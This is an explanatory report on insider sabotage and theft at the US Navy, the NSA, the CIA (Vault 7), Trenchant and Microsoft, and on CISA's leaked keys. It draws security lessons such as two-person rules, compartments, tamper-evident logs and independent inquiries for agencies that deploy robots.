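Richard Sylvestre was one of three system administrators at a US Navy centre in Naples, Italy, that tracked ships, submarines and underwater obstructions to prevent collisions. His company bid for a contract to replace one of the other administrators, but lost to SAIC. He admitted that he wanted to make the new administrator "look bad" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, *Former Navy Contractor Sentenced for Damaging Navy Computer System*, 2007). On 19 May 2006, shortly before he left Italy on a trip, he secretly programmed malicious commands on five computers.

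Sylvestre scheduled the commands with cron, a standard tool for starting programs at a set time. Over the next two days they disabled two computers on the watch floor and a database filter. According to Government Executive's *Navy contractor arrested for alleged computer system sabotage* (2006), the SAIC administrator, whom Sylvestre had meant to embarrass, investigated the failure and found code that deleted critical operating system files, as well as similar code waiting on other machines. Investigators traced it to Sylvestre through computer records and interviews. A colleague remembered him proposing the scheme, apparently as a joke.

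The remaining commands would have shut down the whole tracking network, according to the criminal complaint quoted in McGlone (2006), *Navy contractor charged with sabotaging computer system*. Nobody was hurt, and Sylvestre denied intending a collision. He pleaded guilty to intentionally damaging a Navy computer network. In April 2007 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, three years of supervised release, a $10,000 fine and $25,007 in restitution.

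American courts have punished theft of secrets more severely. Christopher Glenn, another systems administrator, got ten years in 2015 for taking classified files from military computers, according to *Palm Beach County Resident Sentenced for Violations of the Espionage Act* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, 2015). The penalty for sabotage may therefore not deter a technician who wants revenge.

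A clearance is supposed to establish that someone is trustworthy. In *U.S. Government Contractor Injects Malicious Software into Critical Military Computers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007) wanted a second safeguard that limits how far anyone has to be trusted, such as reviewing or auditing changes to code. A reader, TED Vinson, objected in a comment that Sylvestre was an administrator rather than a developer. Vinson thought that it was almost impossible to stop someone with root access from sabotaging a complicated system, and that the only real remedy would be to rebuild the computers from clean copies when a contractor leaves, which risks an interruption.

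Both are partly right. An audit could not have stopped Sylvestre from typing the commands, but if it had sent another administrator a list of new scheduled tasks that evening, that person might have deleted them in time. Secure boot might not have helped at all, because a scheduled task can misuse programs the manufacturer has signed, including the ordinary command for deleting files. On a robot, such a task could cut the motors during a mission while the technician responsible was in another country. A force can reduce this risk with little extra work by having a second person check every robot's scheduled tasks before a technician leaves.

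Barrence Anthony's case shows the danger of letting people keep their access when they are about to lose their jobs. Anthony was a systems engineer for a contractor that ran technology for the US Army Chaplain Corps. After learning from a tip that the company was going to dismiss him, he deleted every user and administrator account except his own, according to Dark Reading's *Man Sentenced to Prison for Cyber Sabotage* (2019). The company lost over $1.1 million, and Anthony went to prison for two years. A robot fleet needs a recovery account that no single technician can delete.

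### Executive Order 13587, monitoring and the two-person rule

The US government already had a policy on insiders when Snowden began copying files. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had given WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which requires every agency that uses classified networks to run an insider threat programme. The order also created a national task force to develop common standards. Under the standards issued in 2012, an agency must put a senior official in charge, train its staff, monitor what users do on classified networks, and combine information from its security, personnel and computer departments. An analyst could then connect a reprimand with a burst of downloads two weeks later, the interval the House committee reports in Snowden's case.

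User activity monitoring usually starts with a small program on each workstation. It records logins, opened files, printing and copying to removable drives, and sometimes captures keystrokes or the screen. It sends these records to a central server, where software compares them with fixed rules or with the person's normal behaviour. An analyst then reviews the alerts. Administrators are the hardest to monitor, since they may be able to switch the program off or edit its records. The records are safer on a server that the monitored administrators cannot change.

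The NSA's main response to Snowden was a list of improvements called "Secure the Net". It included a two-person rule for copying data to removable media, under which one administrator would request the transfer and a second would have to approve it. The House committee also told the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most powerful administrators and to some of those one level below. The committee judged that three relatively simple measures would have greatly reduced or prevented the theft: two-person transfers, automatic detection of malicious downloading, and disabled drives on the computers of staff who did not need them.

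A two-person rule cannot stop two administrators who collude, and it provides little protection if the second person approves everything without looking. It also slows repairs, which may be why agencies find it hard to introduce. In July 2014, more than a year after the first disclosures, the NSA had not finished many of the improvements, including some of the simple ones, and four were still incomplete in August 2016. That month, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. The FBI also arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who later admitted he had been taking classified material home since the late 1990s.

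The NSA had not fully put these controls in place, so these failures do not prove that the controls are useless. But an order from the president and a direct instruction from Congress were not enough to get them installed quickly, and a police force that buys robots will have less money and less outside pressure than the NSA. It could start by requiring a second person only for the few acts that affect every robot, such as approving an update or creating an administrator. If it has only one technician, the second person could work for a neighbouring force.

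### Nathan Laatsch and the October 2026 arrest

Nathan Laatsch's crime was especially embarrassing because he worked on insider threats. Good Morning America reports that court documents describe him as a data scientist and IT specialist for information security in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Belmore (2026), in *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*, reports that his work involved monitoring the agency's systems for the kind of conduct he later admitted. On 26 August 2026 Laatsch pleaded guilty to transmitting national defence information. A judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027, and the maximum sentence is life in prison.

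Laatsch offered secrets to a friendly foreign government by email in early 2025. To prove who he was, he attached photographs of two government identity cards with his name and face blacked out. Investigators identified him from the details still visible, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. An undercover FBI agent then posed as a representative of that government. Laatsch copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk, and DIA cameras recorded him folding the pages into his socks. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Virginia. The FBI controlled both deliveries, so no foreign government received the material.

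Laatsch wrote notes on paper, which avoided the controls on printers and removable drives that the NSA had adopted after Snowden. Monitoring software can record which documents a person opens, but not what that person writes by hand. According to the published court record, the investigation began with the email rather than an alert from the DIA's own monitoring. The case is therefore good evidence that undercover work can catch an insider, but poor evidence that the programme that employed him can do so.

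In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a systems integration developer for a CIA contractor. Prosecutors accuse him of passing classified information to his girlfriend, who published it in her Substack newsletter. The charge is unproved. Trotta (2026), in *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack*, reports that Brinksman's public defender declined to comment. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), Brinksman had a top secret clearance and "reached far outside his own duties".

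An FBI affidavit alleges that Brinksman opened at least five reports in a classified CIA database (Gosztola, *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*, 2026). The articles at issue appeared between 11 March and 5 October. According to EconoTimes' *FBI Alleges Contractor Leaked Information Reflected in Five Classified Reports* (2026), the complaint links records of his access to the articles. The CIA referred the case to the authorities. If the allegations are true, the CIA's access records helped to identify a leaker only after the fact, and the articles continued for almost seven months. Stricter permissions might have prevented the leak by stopping a developer from opening reports he did not need.

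### How many insiders there are, and why screening finds the wrong people

Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), written for a Defense Department research centre, covers 209 people known to have spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015, about three a year. Reports of leaks are more common. Agencies referred an average of 39 leaks a year to the Justice Department between 2009 and 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to department figures obtained by Steven Aftergood, a researcher on government secrecy.

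Neither count measures the number of disloyal insiders. One person can cause several referrals, and most referrals never lead to a conviction. The jump in 2017 could mean that more people leaked, or that agencies reported leaks more eagerly. Both counts leave out sabotage. More importantly, they include only detected cases, and without knowing how many insiders escaped detection, nobody can calculate what share the monitoring programmes catch.

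Screening is also difficult because leakers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 million people hold clearances, 40 of them are leakers, and a test flags 99% of leakers and clears 99% of everyone else.

| Illustrative figures | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakers | about 40 | fewer than 1 | 40 |
| Innocent people | about 40,000 | about 3.96 million | 3,999,960 |

The probability that a flagged person is a leaker is (0.99 × 40) ÷ (0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 3,999,960), or about 0.1%. The test is far more accurate than any real test of loyalty and finds nearly every leaker, but about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags are innocent.

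A second test of the same quality, given only to those flagged by the first, would leave about 39 leakers and 400 innocent people flagged, so roughly one in 11 of them would be a leaker. This calculation holds only if the two tests make mistakes independently. Someone who works odd hours because of a sick child might fail both for the same reason.

Daily monitoring repeats the problem. In another invented example, a robot manufacturer monitors 200 employees, and each innocent employee has a 1% chance of triggering an alert each working day. That produces about two false alerts a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days. Analysts who have seen hundreds of false alerts may dismiss the real one. Teixeira's colleagues feared an overreaction, and a programme that often accuses innocent people would give such colleagues more reason to keep quiet.

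Looking for forbidden acts is usually better than looking for suspicious people. If no technician ever has a legitimate reason to copy a robot's private key, any attempt deserves an immediate investigation, and false alarms should be rare. This requires the force to decide in advance what each job involves. Snowden's job was so broad that copying files in bulk was normal.

### Whistleblowing and its protected channels

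Unauthorised disclosures can reveal that the government is breaking the law, yet insider threat programmes treat them all as security failures. Snowden, for example, exposed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise this collection, and Congress ended it that year. The Federation of American Scientists argues that congressional oversight had failed before the leak, because the intelligence committees did not represent the full range of public concern about surveillance.

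The disclosures also did harm, though its extent is secret. The House committee says most of the documents concerned military and intelligence programmes unrelated to privacy. Its published highlights mention 13 high-risk issues that a Defense Department review had identified by June 2016 (House Intelligence Committee). Gellman, who believes the disclosures did much more good than harm, accepts that they did some damage. The case for exposing the phone programme is strong, but it does not justify copying everything within reach, most of which could not have shown anyone breaking the law.

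Protected channels are meant to make such a choice unnecessary. Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees and contractors can take urgent concerns, including classified details, to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials. The House committee found no evidence of this and argues that he could have used the 1998 law. It concedes that the law did not explicitly prohibit retaliation but says a Defense Department regulation would have protected him. Gellman cites a Washington Post examination that found the claim of protection largely incorrect. Congress did not give intelligence contractors clearer protection until 2018.

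Official channels for whistleblowers have a mixed record. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped a Defense Department inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance project. Prosecutors later charged him under the Espionage Act over documents he had kept, but the case ended in 2011 with only a misdemeanour. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported that an unfinished official review of 190 retaliation complaints at six intelligence agencies had found only one that the whistleblower won. But an intelligence officer's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine reached Congress in 2019, after officials had held it back for weeks, and led to Trump's impeachment.

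The 1998 law does not cover a city police officer who believes that colleagues are using drones to spy on lawful protesters. That officer depends on state law and local oversight. Proof of such misuse would normally be in flight logs and recorded video, not in source code or keys. If an independent inspector can read those records, the officer only has to tell the inspector which day to check. The force can then keep its keys secret without hiding what it does with its robots.

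## The CIA and Trenchant: insiders who built and managed secret software

Snowden, Teixeira and Sylvestre maintained computers on which other people did the secret work. Secrets are harder to keep from developers and managers, because developers have to read code to write it and managers can usually ask to see whatever their staff produce. A developer stole secret hacking tools from the CIA, and a manager stole such tools from Trenchant, a company that sells them to the United States and its allies.

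These tools are built around exploits, programs that use a flaw in someone else's software. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet repaired. The two thefts are the closest public parallel to losing the source code of an armed robot, because anyone with a copy of the stolen code could use it to do harm. But an exploit is useful only until the flaw is repaired, so its owner depends on secrecy. A robot manufacturer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and design a robot that stays safe after its code leaks, an option that neither the CIA nor Trenchant had.

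### The CIA's development network

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. It called the collection Vault 7, and over the following months it published manuals and other internal documents on 35 tools, with a small amount of source code. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the breach the largest data loss in the agency's history. Senator Ron Wyden made the report public in 2020, with large parts blacked out.

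The tools came from DevLAN, the network where the centre's developers wrote and stored their software. DevLAN had passed its formal security approval and met all the agency's requirements, but the task force described day-to-day security as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. Most of the sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments, and users could access old data indefinitely. DevLAN also had no user activity monitoring and no robust way to audit its servers.

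When people share a password, a log can show that "the administrator" copied a file but not which person did it. Removing one person's access also means changing the password for everyone, which is a reason to put it off.

DevLAN could meet the requirements because they were looser for "mission systems", the networks that individual units built for their own operations, than for the CIA's main office network. The units argued that they needed speed and special functions, and the agency largely let them police themselves. Security reviews of people with powerful accounts also focused on the office network and left out the developers of the hacking tools. No single officer had the power to make sure that every system was secure.

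A robot manufacturer could easily have the same gap. Its IT department may run the office computers well while the engineers look after their own code repository and build server. A police force that asks a supplier for a security certificate should therefore check which networks the certificate covers.

The task force estimated that a CIA employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The agency had too few records to narrow the range. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force admitted that if a hostile state had received the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. A hostile state that obtained a military robot's code would have strong reason to keep quiet until it could use what it had learned.

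### Joshua Schulte's access and conviction

The task force did not name the employee, but prosecutors later identified him as Joshua Schulte, a developer at the centre who had also administered some of its servers. According to their case at trial, managers took Schulte off a project after a dispute with a colleague, and he used his administrator privileges to restore his own access. In April 2016 managers moved those privileges from the developers to another group and warned Schulte, but he still had an administrator session open on one server. On 20 April he used it to regain control, copied backups of the centre's archives and deleted log files to hide what he had done. Prosecutors said he then sent the material to WikiLeaks.

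At his first trial, in 2020, Schulte's lawyers argued that DevLAN was so insecure that many other people could have taken the files. The jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the main charges. Schulte represented himself at a second trial in 2022 and again denied the theft, but that jury convicted him on nine counts. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered a separate conviction involving child sexual abuse images. It is hard to know how much the poor security influenced the first jury, but shared passwords and missing logs help a defendant argue that somebody else did it.

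The managers were right to take away Schulte's privileges, but they did it incompletely. Cancelling a permission may stop new logins without ending an open session. When a robot manufacturer removes a developer's access, it also needs to close every open session, change any shared passwords and replace any keys the developer could have copied. Ideally, it does all this before the developer learns that access is being removed. Barrence Anthony, the Army contractor's engineer who deleted his colleagues' accounts, knew in advance that he would be dismissed.

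### The Gold folder and compartments for source code

The Gold folder, which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code, was better protected than the rest of DevLAN. WikiLeaks claimed it had published only a small part of its collection, but the task force judged with "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have Gold. The investigators noted that WikiLeaks had published older material from Stash, the developers' code repository, although Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. They also thought Gold's size, several terabytes, had made it harder to copy.

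This comparison suggests that extra protection helped, but it is not strong evidence. WikiLeaks may have had Gold and chosen not to publish it. Size alone could also explain the result. At 100 megabytes per second, a plausible speed for a portable hard drive, 180 gigabytes takes half an hour to copy and five terabytes takes about 14 hours. A robot's source code, without its video and maps, might fit on a thumb drive, so its size would not protect it.

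The task force recommended dividing "knowledge, tools, and people" and enforcing strict need-to-know access to hacking tools. A robot manufacturer could do this by keeping the code for walking, the radio, the camera and the weapon release in separate repositories, each with its own list of people allowed to read it. Developers of the walking software would not need the weapon release's source code. They could test against a compiled version, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, and a description of the commands it accepts. A build server would then combine the parts.

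Suppose a robot manufacturer has 100 developers and ten repositories. If every developer can read every repository, any one of them can leak all ten. If each can read only two, a disloyal developer can leak only a fifth of the repositories, and an average of 20 people can leak any given repository. The chance that somebody leaks something stays the same, but the loss is smaller and investigators have fewer suspects.

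Compartments slow some work, because a fault that involves both the radio and the walking software may need two teams to find it. Fewer people can review each piece of code. AI tools also make compiled software easier to analyse.

The greater weakness is that all the parts can still be accessed together in several places. The build server needs every part, and the backups contain them all. If the prosecutors' account of Schulte is right, separate repositories would not have stopped him, because he took the backups. To guard against this, the manufacturer would have to encrypt each repository's backup with a different key and give those keys to different people. At many companies, the person at the top also has access to every part.

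### Peter Williams's sales to a Russian broker

The American defence contractor L3Harris created Trenchant in 2018 by merging two Australian companies, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. It also seems to have limited staff access to each other's work. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) cites a TechCrunch report that separate teams worked on Google's Chrome browser and on iPhones. A developer on the iPhone side said he had no access to the Chrome exploits.

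Peter Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, and joined one of Trenchant's predecessors by 2016. He became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. As a "super user" of the company's secure network, he could see all its data, activity and logs, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article in journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day.

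Williams copied code to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. According to court documents cited in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), he moved it to a personal computer and removed details that pointed to him or his employer before sending it to the buyer. An air gap prevents strangers from reaching a network over the internet, but it cannot stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building. Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, does not stop an employee from logging in to his own account.

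The buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian company that trades in exploits. Williams approached it in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), the Department of Justice's charging document, lists seven trade secrets he stole up to June 2025 and an eighth he passed on between that June and August. His first contract was for about $240,000 and another was for $2 million. In all, his contracts promised up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received about $1.3 million.

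The contracts also promised further payments for updates and support. In one, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. A buyer of stolen robot code would probably want each new release too, so an insider who stays in the job is worth more to the buyer than one who leaves with a single copy. Repeated copying also gives the company more chances to notice the theft.

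Williams's high pay and years in intelligence did not make him safe to trust with everything. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the period of the thefts. His lawyer and family told the court about depression, burnout and money worries, while prosecutors blamed greed and pointed to more than $700,000 spent on holidays.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, his house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, each with a maximum of ten years. His lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products. Much of a police robot's source code would presumably also be commercial and unclassified,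 so someone who stole it might face a similar sentence, far shorter than Schulte's.

Williams admitted that he cost Trenchant $35 million. That figure seems to come from his own estimate, in an FBI interview, of what two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors asked the court to order him to repay the full amount. Zero Day reports that in May 2026 the judge ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million in restitution under his plea agreement. The companies' evidence of their losses is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the actual loss.

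### The inquiry that Williams oversaw

In October 2024, the month Williams was promoted, the FBI alerted Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that an unauthorised vendor was selling a component of one of its products and opened an internal inquiry. Williams supervised the company investigator who carried it out. They concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had "improperly accessed the internet from an air-gapped device".

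In February 2025 the iPhone developer was called to Trenchant's London office for what he thought was a team-building event. Williams suspended him over a video call, saying the company suspected him of having a second job. Trenchant later fired him. Colleagues told him that he was suspected of stealing Chrome exploits, which he denies. Prosecutors say that Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's conduct. The court documents contain nothing about whether Williams set out to frame the developer, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

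The FBI had meanwhile opened its own investigation. When agents interviewed Williams on 2 July 2025, he told them that the most likely thief was someone with access to the secure network who had copied the code to a phone or an external drive. He had used this method, and had sent the eighth tool to Operation Zero days before. On 6 August the agents showed him receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. Most of that evidence came from his dealings with the buyer, so he could not control it as he could an inquiry inside the company.

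An independent inquiry might have saved the developer's job and prevented the eighth sale, although the FBI's independent investigation also took about nine months. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors do not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

Uren considers the theft almost as serious as a leak from an intelligence agency, but he argues that governments cannot develop all their exploits themselves. He expects them to demand stricter personnel security from contractors. Better vetting could help, but Williams had already spent years in an intelligence agency. Limiting what a general manager can copy would be more reliable. Williams may have written some of the stolen code, so perhaps he once needed access to it, but there is no obvious reason why the head of a company, acting alone, should be able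 to copy any of its products to a portable drive.

### Controls that bind a manager

Compartments can restrict a manager if the manager's account has only the access to code that the job requires. The head of a robot company needs to know whether the weapon-release software is late, over budget or failing its tests, and can learn this without opening the code. In an emergency, the head could ask for temporary access, with a record sent to the board or the customer.

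A company with an air-gapped network still has to copy software off it to supply customers. It could allow copying at only one computer and, as the NSA planned after Snowden, require a second person to approve each transfer. The approver must not work for the person making the request, because Williams, as general manager, could probably have got a signature from one of his own staff just by asking. An approver at L3Harris or the government customer would have been freer to ask why he was taking a copy to Sydney.

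There is no public evidence that Williams altered Trenchant's logs. But his ability to read them may have helped him judge what the company would notice, and prosecutors say that Schulte deleted logs at the CIA. One defence is to link the entries with a hash function, as used in digital signatures. The fingerprint of entry number *i* is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and ‖ means that the two are joined together. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer fits, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. The outsider can then detect a change to any entry made before the last one they received, without ever seeing the entries themselves. However, the method cannot reveal an act that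 nobody logged, such as copying from a computer on which someone had switched the logging off.

An investigation of a leak should begin with a list of everyone who could have taken the material. Nobody on the list should choose the investigator, supervise the work, see the evidence or discipline other suspects. At Trenchant this rule would have excluded Williams on the first day. In a small company it may exclude every senior manager, in which case the parent company or the customer has to appoint the investigator. A police force whose chief has access to the robot's administrator account could agree in advance that another force or the state prosecutor will investigate.

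### The Coruna iPhone toolkit

Stolen code can also pass from its first buyer to others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone hacking toolkit with 23 exploits, which its users could combine into five complete attacks. The toolkit worked on iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Visiting a malicious web page was enough to compromise a vulnerable phone.

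Google's researchers saw three users of the toolkit in 2025. In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency.

The exploits contained detailed notes in native English, but the modules that stole from cryptocurrency wallets wrote their logs in Chinese. The criminals, or someone who supplied them, had apparently kept the expensive exploits and added the modules for theft. A thief could similarly move a robot's navigation software to another machine and give it a different mission. Replacing the original robots' keys would not prevent this.

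Google does not name Trenchant or Williams. Its researchers say it is "unclear" how the exploits passed between the three users, but they suspect an active second-hand market.

The evidence of an American origin comes from other people. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the mobile security firm iVerify, sees similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from "threat actors affiliated with the U.S. government", according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had at least partly developed Coruna, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Their account makes a link to Trenchant plausible, but neither L3Harris nor the US government has confirmed it in the published reports.

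The evidence linking Coruna to Williams is weaker. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), the US Treasury says Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". A suspected Russian group later used Coruna. But prosecutors have never said which devices or programs Williams's eight components attacked, and the first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, not the Russian group. Even if Trenchant wrote Coruna, the toolkit could have leaked through a government customer or another employee. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that TechCrunch's report mentions the Williams case but leaves open how the toolkit leaked.

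Williams's own admissions are better evidence that his code spread. He told the FBI that he had recognised code used by a South Korean broker as code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He then sold the Russians at least one more tool. When he pleaded guilty, the US Attorney in Washington said buyers had "likely used" the exploits against many victims, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The prosecution has not publicly identified any of the victims.

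### A plan for the day the code is public

The CIA's centre had concentrated on building hacking tools and neglected to prepare "mitigation packages" in case those tools became public. Such a package might include a warning to the maker of the software the tool exploits, a way to detect the tool and a list of operations to stop. Staff who start writing one after a leak lose time while other people are already studying the code.

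Coruna shows how long a toolkit can remain dangerous after the flaws it exploits are fixed. It does not work on the latest version of iOS, and Apple fixed one of the flaws in iOS 15.2, released in 2021. Yet the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw and two others to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in March 2026. Phones that nobody had updated were still worth attacking. Robots that miss updates while in storage or on a long deployment would be vulnerable in the same way.

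A manufacturer and its customers can decide beforehand what to do about each kind of leak.

| What leaks | First response | What may stay exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Search it for flaws as an attacker would, and send out repairs | Robots that have not been updated |
| Reports of unrepaired flaws | Turn off the affected functions and repair the most dangerous flaws first | Flaws in the hardware |
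| One robot's private key | Cancel the key and give the robot a new one | Other machines that are offline and still trust the old key |
| What a robot does when it loses its signal | Change the behaviour and vary the route home | Robots already on a mission |
| Sensor limits | Change tactics or add another kind of sensor | Robots waiting for new parts |

The plan also has to name someone who can order the robots out of service, and a deputy for when that person is away. The decision is hard for an army that relies on robots to bring back its wounded, because withdrawing them could lead to deaths that a possible attack might not cause. A sensible compromise might be to disconnect the weapons or remote access and keep the robots working.

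A manufacturer should respond to a theft before it knows exactly what the thief took. Seven months after WikiLeaks announced Vault 7, the CIA still could not say within a factor of 100 how much data it had lost. Unless reliable logs show otherwise, the manufacturer has to assume the thief copied everything within reach, including old versions and backups. It should also warn every customer immediately, because all of them may be running the same code. A company worried about its reputation may want to delay that warning, so a police force could set a deadline for it in the purchase contract.

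## Microsoft's stolen signing key and a US cyber agency's exposed keys

A manufacturer whose source code leaks can still protect its robots if the keys stay secret. But a copied key works as well as the original. In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. In 2026 a contractor published keys belonging to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A robot fleet that operators control through a cloud service would depend on the same kinds of key, although neither case involved a robot.

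### How one key opened the mail of 22 organisations

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, a login server checks the password and issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user and expires after a set time. The server signs the token with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox without receiving the password. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore create a token for any user, without knowing a password or passing a second login check.

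In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using a stolen Microsoft signing key to break into Exchange Online accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. It belonged to the login system for consumer accounts, where staff replaced keys infrequently and by hand. They stopped replacing them altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual work. Microsoft had no automatic alert for the age of the remaining keys.

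The 2016 key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but it could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, including government mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had started publishing the public keys for consumers and organisations in one list, but it had not properly updated the software that distinguished between them. As a result, the organisations' mail service accepted tokens signed with either kind of key.

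Storm-0558 got into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion in mid-June, because its security staff had written their own alarm, known as Big Yellow Taxi. The alarm used a log of access to messages and flagged programs that accessed a mailbox in unusual ways. It had given false positives before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated anyway. They could see the log only because the department paid for a premium licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence and learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft a week later.

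The board recommended that cloud companies give customers such logs free and keep them for at least six months. A police force should ask the same of the company that hosts its robots' control system, although a small force may struggle to analyse the logs. A small force could start with a simple rule, such as one that triggers an alert whenever an unregistered tablet connects to a robot.

When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when the key was stolen. In September 2023 it had announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. It found no sign of a malicious insider, but it lacked the logs that might have shown what happened.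 Because Microsoft cannot explain the theft, it has little basis for promising that future keys will be safe.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft has since rebuilt much of this system. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says that by September 2024 the company had moved the keys that sign consumer and business logins into special hardware, where they are replaced automatically. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign business logins to "confidential" computing, which is designed to protect a program's memory even from the machine's administrator. Its standard software checked more than 94% of its business login tokens, which makes a mistake like the 2023 one less likely. It had also narrowed what many individual keys can sign.

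Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that phishing-resistant login methods cover 99.97% of the company's user and device pairs. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three security objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced.

Microsoft reported these figures itself, and they measure how widely it has installed the controls, not how well the controls would withstand an attack. In 2023 attackers needed only one neglected key, so the few systems still without the controls could pose a disproportionate risk.

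### CISA's keys on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in project folders called repositories. On 15 May 2026 Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for secrets, told the journalist Brian Krebs about a repository named "Private-CISA". Despite its name, anyone could read it. Krebs on Security (2026) traced it to an employee of Nightwing, a CISA contractor. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who examined the files, suspected the employee was using GitHub to copy them between a work laptop and a home computer.

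The repository held 844 megabytes of data. One file contained administrator credentials for three accounts on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government. Another listed usernames and unencrypted passwords for dozens of internal systems, and many of the passwords were a system's name followed by the year. The contractor had switched off the GitHub setting that stops users from publishing keys. Lack of training does not seem to explain this, since Krebs wrote in a comment under the article that the repository contained the contractor's certificates from about a dozen security courses.

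The contractor created the repository on 13 November 2025, so it was public for about six months. Some of the most sensitive secrets were apparently added only in late April. Krebs (2026), in *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak*, reports that Valadon said nine automated alerts had gone unanswered. GitGuardian sends such alerts to the account that exposed the secret, so perhaps only the contractor saw them.

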